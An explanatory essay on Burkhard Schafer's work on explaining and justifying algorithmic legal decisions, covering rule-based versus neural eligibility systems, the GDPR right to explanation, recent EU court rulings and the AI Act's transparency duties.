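# Burkhard Schafer on explaining and justifying algorithmic legal decisions

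## Schafer's work and the terms of the debate

Public agencies, courts and companies use software to make decisions about people, such as whether a household qualifies for food assistance. This is usually called automated decision-making, even when an official plays some part in the decision. Someone who receives a refusal may want to know how the software arrived at it. They may also want to know whether the law supports it, which is a separate question, and they may want somebody to reconsider it. Lawyers and computer scientists have argued for about a decade over how much of this the law guarantees and how much engineers can provide.

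Burkhard Schafer, Professor of Computational Legal Theory at the University of Edinburgh, works on both the law that governs technology and the technology that lawyers, police and courts use. He studied theory of science, logic, theoretical linguistics, philosophy and law at Mainz, Munich, Florence and Lancaster, according to his staff profile, Edinburgh Law School's *Professor Burkhard Schafer*. The University of Graz's *CV Burkhard Schafer* states that he has taught at Edinburgh since 1996, has held the chair since 2010, and has worked closely with prosecutors, police and defence lawyers on the use of AI in criminal investigations. Drawing on his training in logic and linguistics, he asks what follows from a legal rule once it is written in a formal language, and whether the formal version still means what the original meant. "Computational legal theory", as Schafer uses the phrase, studies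 how far computers can represent legal thought and where such representations fail. In 2018 he also discussed with a Law Society commission whether the profession could certify legal AI in the way it certifies human practitioners, according to Edinburgh Law School's *Professor Burkhard Schafer gives evidence to Law Society of England and Wales* (2018).

### Code as law

Software can constrain people much as a legal rule does. An online form that rejects applications after midnight enforces a deadline without any official acting. In a 2023 interview with the University of Graz, Schafer said that such code "counts as" law only if people decide that it should. He takes the expression from the philosopher John Searle, who used it for facts that depend on collective acceptance, such as a printed piece of paper counting as money. Schafer thinks the decision can be good in some settings and very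 bad in others, so somebody has to make it deliberately and take responsibility for it.

Schafer compares turning a statute into a program with translating between languages. Translation is always possible, even trivially so, but it always loses some of the original meaning, and the translators add nuances of their own. Suppose a benefit is open only to people who are not "absent" from the country. A programmer who stores absence as true or false has to decide whether a weekend abroad counts, which the statute left for officials and tribunals to argue over. On this account, computational legal theory must work out exactly what a given translation loses and when people may treat the code as if it were law anyway.

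Schafer also holds that every piece of legal technology "amplifies some aspects of justice and silences others". The interview gives no example, but one would be a program that applies identical thresholds to every claimant. This serves equal treatment but leaves no room for the leniency an official might have shown in a case of hardship. Judging whether that is worthwhile requires a view of what law is and what a just society would look like. Schafer thinks both are needed before anyone can say that a legal program gives the "right" answer or does more good than harm.

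He contrasts this position with "code is law", the slogan that the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig made famous in the late 1990s. Schafer objects that the word "is" makes regulation by software look like a discovery about nature instead of a choice, and suggests that nothing is lost when code replaces a legal rule. He adds that Lessig probably did not intend this.

The caveat matters because the two hold similar views on choice. Lessig (2000), in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, wrote that "the code is not fixed" and that people choose how it regulates. His main example is proof of identity. A driver's licence shown to a police officer reveals name, sex, age and address together, because there is no other simple way to tie the document to its holder. An online certificate could confirm only that a visitor is an adult, or it could disclose everything on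 file. Which design prevails depends on the incentives of the people who write the code. Lessig also did not think of code as a faithful copy of law, and he feared that it would displace constitutional values.

The remaining disagreement is mostly a difference of subject. Lessig asked who should control the architecture of the internet, given that it regulates behaviour whether or not a legislature acts. Schafer asks what happens to a particular legal rule when someone rewrites it as a program. Schafer's question is more immediate for a person who has just lost a benefit, and the answer depends heavily on the kind of program.

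### One benefits claim, two kinds of software

A rule-based system applies rules that people have written, such as a statute translated into code. *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* (2024) traces this approach to work from 1986 that expressed British immigration law in the logic-programming language Prolog. The law was hard to translate because legal rules have layers of exceptions and because Prolog treats whatever it cannot prove as false. In machine learning, developers instead fit a system to data, typically past cases and their outcomes, and nobody writes the rule down.

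A fictional British benefit, which the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon used in a 1993 study, makes the contrast concrete. It pays the costs of visiting a husband or wife in hospital. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, restate it as six conditions, all of which a claimant must meet:

- be of pensionable age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man
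- have paid at least four of the last five contributions
- be the patient's spouse
- not be absent from the United Kingdom
- have capital of no more than £3,000
- live less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or further away than that if an out-patient

Suppose a woman of 58 meets every condition except the one on age. A rule-based system checks the six conditions one by one, finds that 58 is below 60, and refuses. The refusal can state which condition she failed. She can reply that the agency has her date of birth wrong, or challenge the rule itself, for instance because it treats men and women differently.

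Anyone who reads formal notation can also inspect the rule, and doing so here reveals a discrepancy. The prose version allows capital of up to £3,000, while the formula that Steging and colleagues print excludes anyone who has £3,000 or more. A claimant with exactly £3,000 therefore qualifies under the prose version but not under the formula. The slip is trivial and the benefit is made up, but it illustrates Schafer's point about translation, and a reader can catch it because the rule is written out.

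A neural network could also decide her claim. This is a machine-learned system that uses many adjustable weights to turn input numbers into an output. The largest of the three networks that Steging and colleagues trained took in 64 facts about each claimant, 52 of them irrelevant by design, and passed them through three intermediate layers to a single output between 0 (refuse) and 1 (grant). It had roughly 1,800 weights, which training adjusted until the outputs matched the correct decisions in 2,400 example cases. No single weight stands for pensionable age, so no one could cite a line of the system in a letter of refusal.

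On ordinary test cases the networks were right about 99 per cent of the time. Steging and colleagues then built test sets in which a single condition decided the outcome because every claimant met all the others. Accuracy fell to between 50 and 53 per cent when that condition was age, and to 50 per cent when it was distance from the hospital. The woman of 58 belongs with the age cases, on which the network did about as well as chance.

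The gap arose because ineligible claimants in the training data failed about four conditions on average, so a system could ignore two of the six and still classify nearly 99 per cent of cases correctly. Raising the number of examples to 50,000 improved scores on the special tests only a little, to 60 to 67 per cent. Changing the examples so that each ineligible claimant failed exactly one condition helped far more, and a network trained on 50,000 of these cases scored above 97 per cent on both tests.

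The same researchers found a similar failure with real law. They trained networks on 500 cases generated from the Dutch rules on when a person must pay for damage they have caused. Overall accuracy was 98 to 99 per cent, but when the only unmet condition was that the act be attributable to the person, the networks still predicted liability 87.5 per cent of the time.

These networks are tiny by current standards, and a modern system would probably learn all six conditions easily, so the percentages are out of date. The method of testing is still useful, because a high score on ordinary cases does not reveal which rule a system is in effect applying. But Steging and colleagues could write their special tests because they already knew the right rule. An agency that turns to machine learning because nobody has managed to write the rule down is in a worse position to check what its system has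 learned.

Developers can also combine the approaches. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) describes a design for benefit claims in which a language model extracts facts from the claimant's documents and passes them to a separate, readable network of statutory conditions. The system records which conditions it assessed, the evidence it used, and how probable it found eligibility to be. An official can compare the network with the current statute and update it after an amendment. Someone still has to decide which conditions to include and how much weight to give each kind of evidence, which the paper treats as a statutory and institutional decision. Schafer argues in his chapter *Formalising law, or, the return of the Golem* (2023) that hand-written rules also rest on value choices, and that software developers should not be left to make those choices alone.

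### Interpretability, explainability and justification

Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, use "explainable" more narrowly than someone who would apply it to the rule-based system but not to the neural network. Balint Gyevnar and Nick Ferguson are computer scientists at Edinburgh, and the three wrote for the field of explainable AI (XAI), which builds methods for explaining the outputs of AI systems. The paper distinguishes three properties that writers in the field often treat as one.

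Interpretability belongs to a system simple enough for a reasonably skilled person to follow without any further explanation. Their example is a linear regression that predicts a country's population from past figures. In its simplest form such a model is a straight line,

predicted population = a + b × year,

where b is the number of people added each year. Someone with basic statistics can see how the historical data fix a and b and how these produce the forecast.

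Explainability is the ability of a system to supply an explanation along with its output. The regression is interpretable but not explainable, since a layperson shown the values of a and b would probably learn nothing. Combining it with a tool that puts into words which factors moved the forecast produces an explainable system. A neural network with a good enough tool attached can also be explainable without being interpretable.

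The definition is ambiguous. Gyevnar and colleagues first say that an explainable system's output comes with something that has "the syntactic form of an explanation", which a fluent but false sentence would satisfy. They then interpret this as relevantly communicating the system's reasoning, which is much more demanding. Elsewhere they require an XAI system's explanations to be relevant and accurate, so they presumably intend the stronger reading. The difference matters to a claimant, who can usually tell that a letter has the form of an explanation but not whether it is true.

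A justification gives reasons why a decision is right and need not describe how the system produced it. When a self-driving car stops for a pedestrian, its software might output the justification that stopping was lawful and safe. That could be entirely correct without describing how camera images led to the brake command. For the woman of 58, "the law requires claimants to be 60" justifies a refusal whether a rule, a neural network or an official produced it.

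Welfare agencies routinely have to justify their decisions. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2025) studied the notices that California counties send to applicants for food assistance, which are often the only public account of how an agency applied the rules. They used a language model to translate the state's eligibility rules into formal logic, then used a program to check whether the reasons in the notices were consistent with those rules in 50 disputed cases from the public register of appeals. A notice that fails the check does not justify the decision, but the decision may still be correct, since the applicant may be ineligible for a reason the agency never gave. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla also observe that the internal logic of rule-based systems is often as inaccessible to applicants as that of predictive ones. A skilled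 reader can follow six conditions, but may be unable in practice to follow a benefits code with hundreds of cross-references, even if it is interpretable in principle.

Not everyone uses the words this way. The psychologically minded XAI researcher Tim Miller, from whom Gyevnar and colleagues take their account of justification, treats interpretability and explainability as the same thing. A draft taxonomy of AI risk from the US standards agency, NIST (2021), nearly reverses the two meanings. In it, explainability concerns whether people can easily understand how a model operates, and interpretability concerns whether they can use its output to make a meaningful decision. A law requiring an "interpretable" system could therefore mean different things depending on which definition a court adopts.

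### Explanations before and after a decision

An explanation can also be ex-ante, available before the system runs, or ex-post, given after a decision. For the hospital benefit, an ex-ante explanation could be a leaflet that sets out the six conditions or, for the neural network, documentation of what data it uses and where it tends to fail. An ex-post explanation can cover the individual case, for example that the agency refused a claim because its records put the claimant's age at 58. The leaflet lets people object to the criteria in general, but contestation, meaning a challenge that leads somebody to reconsider a decision, usually needs an ex-post explanation because the mistake may be in a single entry in one person's file. In 2023 Gyevnar and colleagues still found it unclear which of the two the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) required.

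XAI researchers use a confusingly similar pair of terms, ante-hoc and post-hoc, for how a tool produces an explanation. An ante-hoc explanation comes directly from the internal workings of an interpretable system, so it is faithful to the decision process by design. A post-hoc explanation is inferred from the output after the decision and may misstate what caused it. The claimant can receive either kind after the decision. When the rule-based system reports that the age condition failed, its explanation is ex-post in the lawyer's sense and ante-hoc in the engineer's. If a separate tool infers why the neural network refused her, its explanation is ex-post and post-hoc, though it could be worded identically.

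Schafer and his co-authors have examined these distinctions in the disputed right to explanation in EU data protection law, the transparency duties of the EU's AI Act, and software built for the justice system.

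## Does data protection law give a right to an explanation?

The GDPR, which the EU adopted in 2016 and has applied since 2018, gives people rights against any organisation that determines how their personal data is used. The legal term for such an organisation is "controller". No article carries the heading "right to explanation", so whether the right exists depends on how five provisions fit together:

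- Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to notify people without being asked, Article 13 when the data comes from the person and Article 14 when it comes from elsewhere. If the controller uses automated decision-making, the notice must include "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences for the person.
- Article 15 lets people ask what a controller is doing with their data. It uses the same phrase about the logic, but a person can make the request after a decision.
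- Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that EU or national law authorises, or that rest on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.
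- Recital 71, in the preamble, adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals help courts to interpret the articles but do not bind anyone.

A welfare agency would normally rely on legal authorisation. In that case, Article 22 does not directly provide the three safeguards but leaves suitable ones to the authorising law. A claimant's right to contest a refusal may therefore depend on national benefits law.

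### The dispute over the text

Goodman and Flaxman (2016) popularized the idea of a right to explanation in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, a short paper for machine-learning researchers. They wrote that the GDPR would "effectively create" such a right, but did little to derive it from the text. They also suggested that an explanation should at least describe how the inputs relate to the predictions. This could show, for example, whether a model is less likely to recommend a loan for a member of a minority. But because it describes the model in general, it might not tell a particular applicant why the bank refused.

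In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) replied that the GDPR guarantees only a limited "right to be informed" about how a system works. The reference to explaining "the decision reached" is in Recital 71, and the legislators left it out of Article 22. Another argument is that a controller sends the Article 13 notice before it has decided anything, so "meaningful information" there can only mean a general description. If the phrase means the same in Article 15, someone who asks after a refusal also gets only a general description. The woman of 58 would receive the leaflet on the hospital benefit but would not be told that she had failed the age condition.

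Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, thought both papers had neglected the most relevant words, "meaningful information". They argued that the information has to be meaningful to the person concerned, who presumably has no technical training. They proposed a functional test, under which the information must at least enable her to exercise her rights, for instance by letting her work out whether she has a discrimination claim. They preferred this test to an appeal to autonomy, which they expected to lose out to concrete interests such as trade secrecy. They also declined to choose between explanations of systems and of decisions, or between ex-ante and ex-post explanations, because a rigid rule might exclude useful technology.

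This is the more natural reading of "meaningful". A general description rarely helps someone contest a particular refusal, and it is hard to see why Article 15 would let people ask for information that the controller already had to send them. But the flexibility also lets a controller choose whichever explanation is cheapest and leave the person to prove that it was inadequate.

### Whether the right would help

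Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, doubted that the right would achieve much even if it existed. Requests for personal data already take a lot of time and persistence, and in their account mainly journalists and insiders use them effectively. An individual explanation can also fail to reveal the fault. If a lender's model disadvantages women, each rejected woman may receive a plausible reason based on her own finances, and the pattern appears only when somebody compares many applicants. The explanation also arrives after the harm. Edwards and Veale warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which explanations become a formality like the privacy policies that people accept without reading.

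They considered some rights to an explanation stronger than others. Since 2016, French law has entitled people to an explanation of administrative decisions made with an algorithm, even when the software only assists an official. On request, the administration must disclose how much the algorithm contributed, what data it used and where the data came from, what operations it carried out, and what parameters it applied to the person's case, with their weights where appropriate. These requirements are much more specific than "meaningful information about the logic involved", but they do not apply to private lenders.

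The legal scholar Emre Bayamlıoğlu started from the right to contest in Article 22(3). According to Gyevnar and colleagues, he argued that transparency is a means to effective contestation and that people should judge it by how much it contributes to that end. This approach avoids some of the dispute about Recital 71, because the right to contest is in the binding text. It still has the weaknesses that Edwards and Veale identified, since somebody has to notice a problem and have the time to pursue it.

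Schafer had by then worked on a remedy that does not depend on individual complaints. He and a group of lawyers and computer scientists wrote a 170-page study for Germany's Expert Council for Consumer Affairs (Edinburgh Law School, *Professor Burkhard Schafer co-authors a major report*, 2018). The group asked how to prevent discrimination when companies use software to assess creditworthiness or vary online prices. It called for a new certification authority and outlined several ways it could operate.

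A certifier could test a scoring system on thousands of applicants before a lender used it, and might find a pattern that no single applicant could see. Certification would be less useful to someone whose file contains a wrong date of birth, because even a well-designed system produces bad decisions from bad data. Certification and individual explanations therefore address different failures, so an argument for one is only a weak argument against the other.

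### A claim inherited from the human official

In 2023 Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer treated the right to explanation as contested. They noted that there was no case law on it, although a case before the EU Court of Justice might favour the right. They also criticised explainable AI researchers for justifying their own design choices by citing the right. They argued that even if the courts recognised it, these researchers might keep building whatever explanations interested them and treat the law as a reason to do so.

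They suggested a different foundation, taken from the philosophers Fleur Jongepier and Esther Keymolen. People often have a legal or moral claim to an explanation when someone else makes a choice that significantly affects them and that they do not understand, whether or not a machine was involved. If an official would have owed a claimant reasons, the agency should not be able to escape that obligation by replacing the official with software, because the automated process "inherits" it.

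The argument works well for public administration, where officials often have a duty to give reasons. It also avoids the restriction created by the word "solely" in Article 22, since the claim exists whether software made all, part or none of the decision. The argument is weaker in private dealings. A shop assistant who declines to sell someone a phone contract usually has no legal duty to explain, so there may be no duty to carry over when software makes the decision. Jongepier and Keymolen's moral claim could fill the gap, but the argument would then rest on that claim, and the comparison with a human decision-maker would add little.

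More generally, the philosopher John Zerilli and his co-authors argued in 2019 that demands for transparency often hold machines to a higher standard than people. People cannot observe the processes in their own brains, and the reasons they give for their decisions may be rationalisations after the fact. On this view, an explanation of a machine's decision should resemble the practical reasons that people give each other, and should not have to describe the machine's inner workings in full.

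This does not refute the inherited-right argument, which supports only a claim to parity, but it does limit what a claimant can get from that argument. If an official could have refused the woman of 58 by citing the age rule, parity does not entitle her to the neural network's weights.

But a machine's decision letter can be worded like an official's and still leave the claimant with less protection. Someone can question an official on appeal, and the official has to defend the stated reason or abandon it. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, argues that post-hoc explanations of complex models are too unreliable to match the safeguards people have against human decisions. He concludes that fully automated decisions should be limited to interpretable models. If he is right, the double standard sometimes runs the other way, and claimants have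 weaker safeguards against machine decisions than against human ones.

His conclusion is probably too strong as a general rule. An agency can check some statements about an opaque model by changing an input and running it again, which nobody can do with an official. The comparison should cover whole procedures, including whether a claimant can test the reason given and whether someone with authority will act on the result.

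### What the Court of Justice decided

The first relevant ruling came in December 2023, in case C-634/21, SCHUFA. A bank had refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score for the applicant. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights of the factors as a trade secret. It also maintained that the bank had made the decision, which would have left the applicant unable to get an explanation from either company, since the bank did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

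The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Companies therefore cannot avoid the rules simply by having one firm calculate the score and an employee at another act on it. The Court did not say how much weight an employee may give a score before drawing "strongly" on it. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions, which applies even if the person never objects.

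The second case, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, dealt with the explanation itself. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, even though her credit score was good. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, and the dispute went to court. According to a summary by Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, a court had already ruled in her favour, and the court responsible for enforcing that ruling wanted to know what Dun & Bradstreet had to do.

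In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The controller must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Radtke points out in *Right to explanation* that disclosing the algorithm is neither necessary nor sufficient. The Court instead suggested telling the customer how much different personal data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet might have to say, for example, that she would have passed with a longer record at her current address. This kind of statement, called a counterfactual explanation, would have been particularly useful here because a good score had somehow led to a refusal.

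A controller may still object that the information contains trade secrets. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that the controller must then submit the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests. The judge can examine the material in closed proceedings. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* reports that an Austrian rule generally denying access when business secrets were at stake was incompatible with EU law. Trade secrecy is therefore no longer a complete defence, but the customer may have to trust a judge's assessment of evidence she never sees.

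The ruling settled the main doubt in the 2023 paper by confirming that the GDPR contains a right to explanation. It also largely answered the question about timing. Articles 13 and 14 still concern general notices, but when someone makes a request under Article 15 after a decision, the data controller must provide information about the procedure used in that case. The word "actually" should rule out a fluent account that misdescribes the system, although the Court did not say how accurate an approximation has to be.

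The doubts about usefulness remain, because the ruling does not make requests less laborious or reveal patterns across many applicants. Radtke also considers it an open question what the right to contest includes. The double-standard objection is stronger here than in a benefits case. If an employee of the phone company had made the decision, the company would probably not have owed the customer any reasons, so the GDPR entitled her to more explanation because a machine decided. One reasonable defence of this difference is that a credit agency supplies many companies, so its mistake can affect the customer's dealings with several of them.

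### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU regulation that sets duties for AI systems according to their risk, has an article headed "Right to explanation". The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk publishes the current text as *Article 86*. A person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The right covers high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include many used in employment, education, credit and law enforcement, but not those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

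Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Radtke therefore thinks that, after the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, it adds little except an explanation of the system's role. He may underestimate it, because Article 22 of the GDPR concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, whereas Article 86 covers any decision that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output". If an official considers a risk score along with other evidence, the decision could fall under Article 86 but not Article 22.

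As of December 2026, Article 86 of the AI Act formally applies, but probably not to any system now in use. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, did not change Article 86. However, it postponed much of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the postponed parts include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A deployer can therefore argue that no system is classified as high-risk yet. A claimant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that the regulation did not postpone that list.

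The amended Article 111(2) is harder to overcome. It exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before Chapter III applied, unless the design changes significantly from that date. The date is ambiguous because part of Chapter III has applied since August 2025, but the preamble ties the exemption to the start of the relevant high-risk rules, which is December 2027. Every system in use in December 2026 predates that. On this reading, a private lender could keep an unchanged system outside Article 86 indefinitely, while systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030.

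Litigants have already tried to use Article 86. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) reports that a court in Sofia referred 17 questions to the Court of Justice in November 2024, in a case about unpaid phone bills. The customer argued that the company's automatic calculation of charges came under Article 86. Smith wrote in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (May 2026) that neither this case nor a second one could succeed on that basis, "at least not yet".

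### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR as domestic law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22, on automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. The EU version prohibits significant decisions that are solely automated unless an exception applies. The UK version generally permits them if the controller provides safeguards, but keeps a stricter rule for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data. A decision counts as solely automated if no human had a "meaningful" part in it.

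The safeguards are information about the decision, an opportunity to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the outcome. The new articles do not use the word "explanation" for any of these. The right to ask for meaningful information about the logic remains in Article 15. When interpreting this right, UK courts may take the Dun & Bradstreet ruling into account but need not follow it.

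So for most automated refusals, a British agency no longer has to find an exception before it lets software decide. But the stricter rule would probably apply to the woman of 58 in the fictional hospital benefit example, because eligibility depends on whether the claimant's spouse is a patient, which is information about health.

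## Why explaining a model does not justify a decision

Someone who receives an explanation may still not know whether the decision was lawful. Take an invented example, in which an agency scores applicants for a benefit. Each score starts at 60, and an applicant needs 50 to pass. One applicant loses 8 points for her income and 12 for her postcode:

60 − 8 − 12 = 40

She fails, but without the postcode deduction she would have scored 52 and passed. Without the income deduction she would have scored 48 and still failed. A letter explaining this would be accurate and would show her how different data would have changed the result, as the Court of Justice suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

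Whether the agency may deduct points for a postcode depends on the law. If the statute requires the agency to adjust for local living costs, the deduction may be fine. If the statute allows only income to be considered, the deduction is unlawful, however accurately the agency describes it. If the agency has some discretion, the answer may depend on whether postcode is a proxy for ethnicity and whether there is a good enough reason to use it. The arithmetic is the same in all three cases, but the applicant still needs to see it, because otherwise she would not know there was a deduction to challenge.

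### Transparency as a means

Gyevnar and colleagues call the general problem the "transparency gap". They say that XAI researchers treat transparency as an end in itself and as a formal property of a computer system in isolation, while lawyers treat it as a means to goals such as accountability and protection from discrimination, which also depend on how developers, operators and affected people deal with each other. The points breakdown makes the benefits score transparent in the technical sense, but for legal purposes the applicant may also need to know who chose the postcode deduction, on what authority, and how she can challenge it.

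Some computer scientists have criticised the AI Act's transparency rules as ineffective, excessive or technically impossible. Gyevnar and colleagues reply that these critics misread the rules as engineering instructions, and that developers should ask which design choices help or hinder the law's aims. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the rules are vague, but it is weaker against the complaint that they are impossible, because a company still has to build something that complies.

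The aims also differ between areas of law. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, derived separate requirements for XAI from data protection, fiduciary duties, and product safety and liability. A tool that meets one set of requirements may not meet another.

Gyevnar and colleagues also distinguish trustworthy systems from accountable ones. A trustworthy system gives its user good reasons to accept an output as correct, while an accountable system lets people assign blame if the output is wrong. An official might reasonably trust the benefits score because it had agreed with careful human assessments. That record would not show whether the developer, the agency or a clerk who mistyped a postcode was responsible for a particular wrongful refusal. The two aims can conflict, because an explanation that increases an official's confidence may make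 the official less likely to look for errors.

To explain the gap further, the paper draws on the German legal theorist Gunther Teubner, who treats law as a social system with its own logic. In his theory, law is "cognitively open but normatively closed", which means that lawyers take in outside facts, including scientific findings, but use legal norms to decide what follows from them. The paper's example is causation. Scientists use the word descriptively, but not every scientific cause is a legal cause. A stabbing might not have happened if a shop had not sold the knife, yet a court would not normally hold that the shop caused the injury, because that would make the shop responsible for it.

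Something similar would happen to the postcode deduction in court. The engineer found that postcode lowered the score by 12 points, and the judge would have to decide whether postcode was a permissible ground. Gyevnar and colleagues think this kind of distortion is unavoidable, even if legislators had more technical knowledge. They want XAI researchers to anticipate how lawyers will "(mis)understand" technical concepts and to design tools accordingly.

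The argument explains why the two vocabularies diverge, but not how to tell a necessary distortion from an ordinary mistake. The paper accepts that some technology laws result from technical ignorance, and a legislator who had misunderstood neural networks could always claim to be following law's own logic. One possible test is whether the altered concept serves an identifiable legal purpose. The narrower concept of causation passes this test because it limits liability.

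### Four proposals, checked against the adopted Act

Gyevnar and colleagues made four proposals for narrowing the gap. They worked mainly from the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, and legislators have since changed some of the wording they criticised. Most of the relevant duties do not apply yet. Those for Annex III systems, which include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, have been postponed to December 2027. For AI in regulated products the date is 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). But the duty to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system, which was in Article 52 of the draft and is now in Article 50, has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*.

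The first proposal was to define transparency. The draft required high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent" but did not explain how much transparency each kind of system needed. Gyevnar and colleagues thought users should at least understand a system's limitations for its intended purpose, so that they rely on it neither too much nor too little. They also suggested matching explanations to risk, so that low-risk systems could produce them automatically while high-risk systems would increasingly involve people, for example through a dialogue that lets someone intervene or contest the result.

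The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 13*, still has no scale for measuring transparency. It requires an "appropriate type and degree of transparency" to help the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer meet their obligations. Courts can use that purpose to interpret the requirement. Another change removed the requirement that the people overseeing a system "fully understand" its capacities and limitations, which the paper considered impossible for black-box models. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, they must be able to "properly understand" the relevant ones.

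The paper described Article 13 as "user-empowering", but the "user" in the draft was the organisation operating the system. In the benefits example, the agency, not the applicant, would receive the instructions for use. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72*, one purpose of these rules is to help deployers fulfil their own obligations. Gyevnar and colleagues were therefore right that the Act treats transparency as a means, but in Article 13 it mainly serves the agency's compliance, and the applicant has to rely on Article 86 or the GDPR.

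Even the agency may not receive an explanation of each score. The instructions must describe the system's capacity to provide information "relevant to explain its output" only "where applicable", so a provider whose system lacks that capacity may have nothing to describe. Article 14 is more demanding, because overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, the "interpretation tools and methods available". Gyevnar and colleagues thought the draft of Article 14 seemed to require explanations after a decision. That reading is still plausible, but a provider could argue that good training and documentation are enough.

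Their second proposal was to assess an AI system and its explanation tool as one unit. Many explanation tools themselves meet the legal definition of an AI system, so a regulator might assess them separately from the systems they explain and miss problems that appear only when the two are combined. Suppose the agency replaces its points score with a neural network, which also gives the applicant 40. One tool might estimate that she lost 8 points for income and 12 for postcode, and another that she lost 15 for income and 5 for postcode. Without the postcode deduction, she would have passed with 52 by the first estimate but failed with 45 by the second. Each tool might have worked well on some other model. They therefore argue against the general use of "model-agnostic" tools, which developers can attach to many kinds of model.

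The adopted Act does not settle the matter. Its definition of an AI system covers machines that infer from inputs how to generate "outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", but does not specify whether internal values, such as the weight a model gives to postcode, count as outputs that someone must be able to interpret. Article 13 treats the capacity to explain as a characteristic of the high-risk system, which favours assessing the system and the explanation tool together when the provider has built the tool in. Whether to assess them together is less clear when an agency buys the tool from another company.

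The third proposal was to certify explanations. Gyevnar and colleagues observed that the draft did not address how explanations affect the people who read them. They argued that an incorrect explanation is "arguably more damaging than no explanation at all". They wanted scientists to measure these effects with human participants, and recommended fact sheets for checking whether an explanation method is correct. They also worried that updating an outdated explanation tool might count as a "substantial modification" and force the provider to have the whole system reassessed, which would discourage improvements.

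Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of most Annex III systems, including benefits systems, assess their own compliance without an independent body. They check their own quality management and technical documentation, as Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out. The Commission can later require outside assessment. A substantial modification still requires a new assessment, unless the system continues to learn and the provider planned the change in advance. Article 43 has no special rule for explanation tools, so the disincentive the paper identified may remain.

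Self-assessment makes technical standards especially important. A provider that follows standards from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC gets a "presumption of conformity", while one that interprets the Act itself risks getting it wrong. Gyevnar and colleagues objected that these bodies lack the expertise and remit to consider human rights. Industry has so much influence in them that they would probably favour transparency that helps companies document compliance over transparency that helps people use or challenge a system.

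It is too early to test this prediction. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the European Union gave the delay as one reason for amending the Act in 2026. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research, and the others were still in development. The paper also called for more academics in standard-setting. Some already take part, though academics do not necessarily have expertise in human rights. For example, James Davenport of the University of Bath presented *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (2025) as convenor of the working group on data.

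The paper preferred the UK government's 2023 plan for existing regulators to supervise AI in their own fields. These regulators often have legal expertise and a statutory duty to consider human rights, and they know what transparency is for in their sector. This is a good argument for finance or medicine but a less convincing one for benefits, because a government department that pays them may have no sector regulator with comparable powers over its decisions.

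### Explaining the data

Finally, Gyevnar and colleagues proposed that XAI should explain datasets as well as algorithms. If the 12-point deduction in the benefits score came from old fraud investigations concentrated on a few neighbourhoods, an explanation that left this out would be incomplete. They recommended "datasheets", which record why and how someone assembled a dataset. They also suggested experiments in which researchers deliberately bias or distort the data and observe how the system changes.

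The European Commission's *Article 10* requires providers to examine where their data comes from, the assumptions behind it and its possible biases. The paper had criticised the draft for covering only training, validation and testing data, categories that do not fit every kind of AI. The final text partly addresses this by applying the duties only to testing data when a system does not involve training a model.

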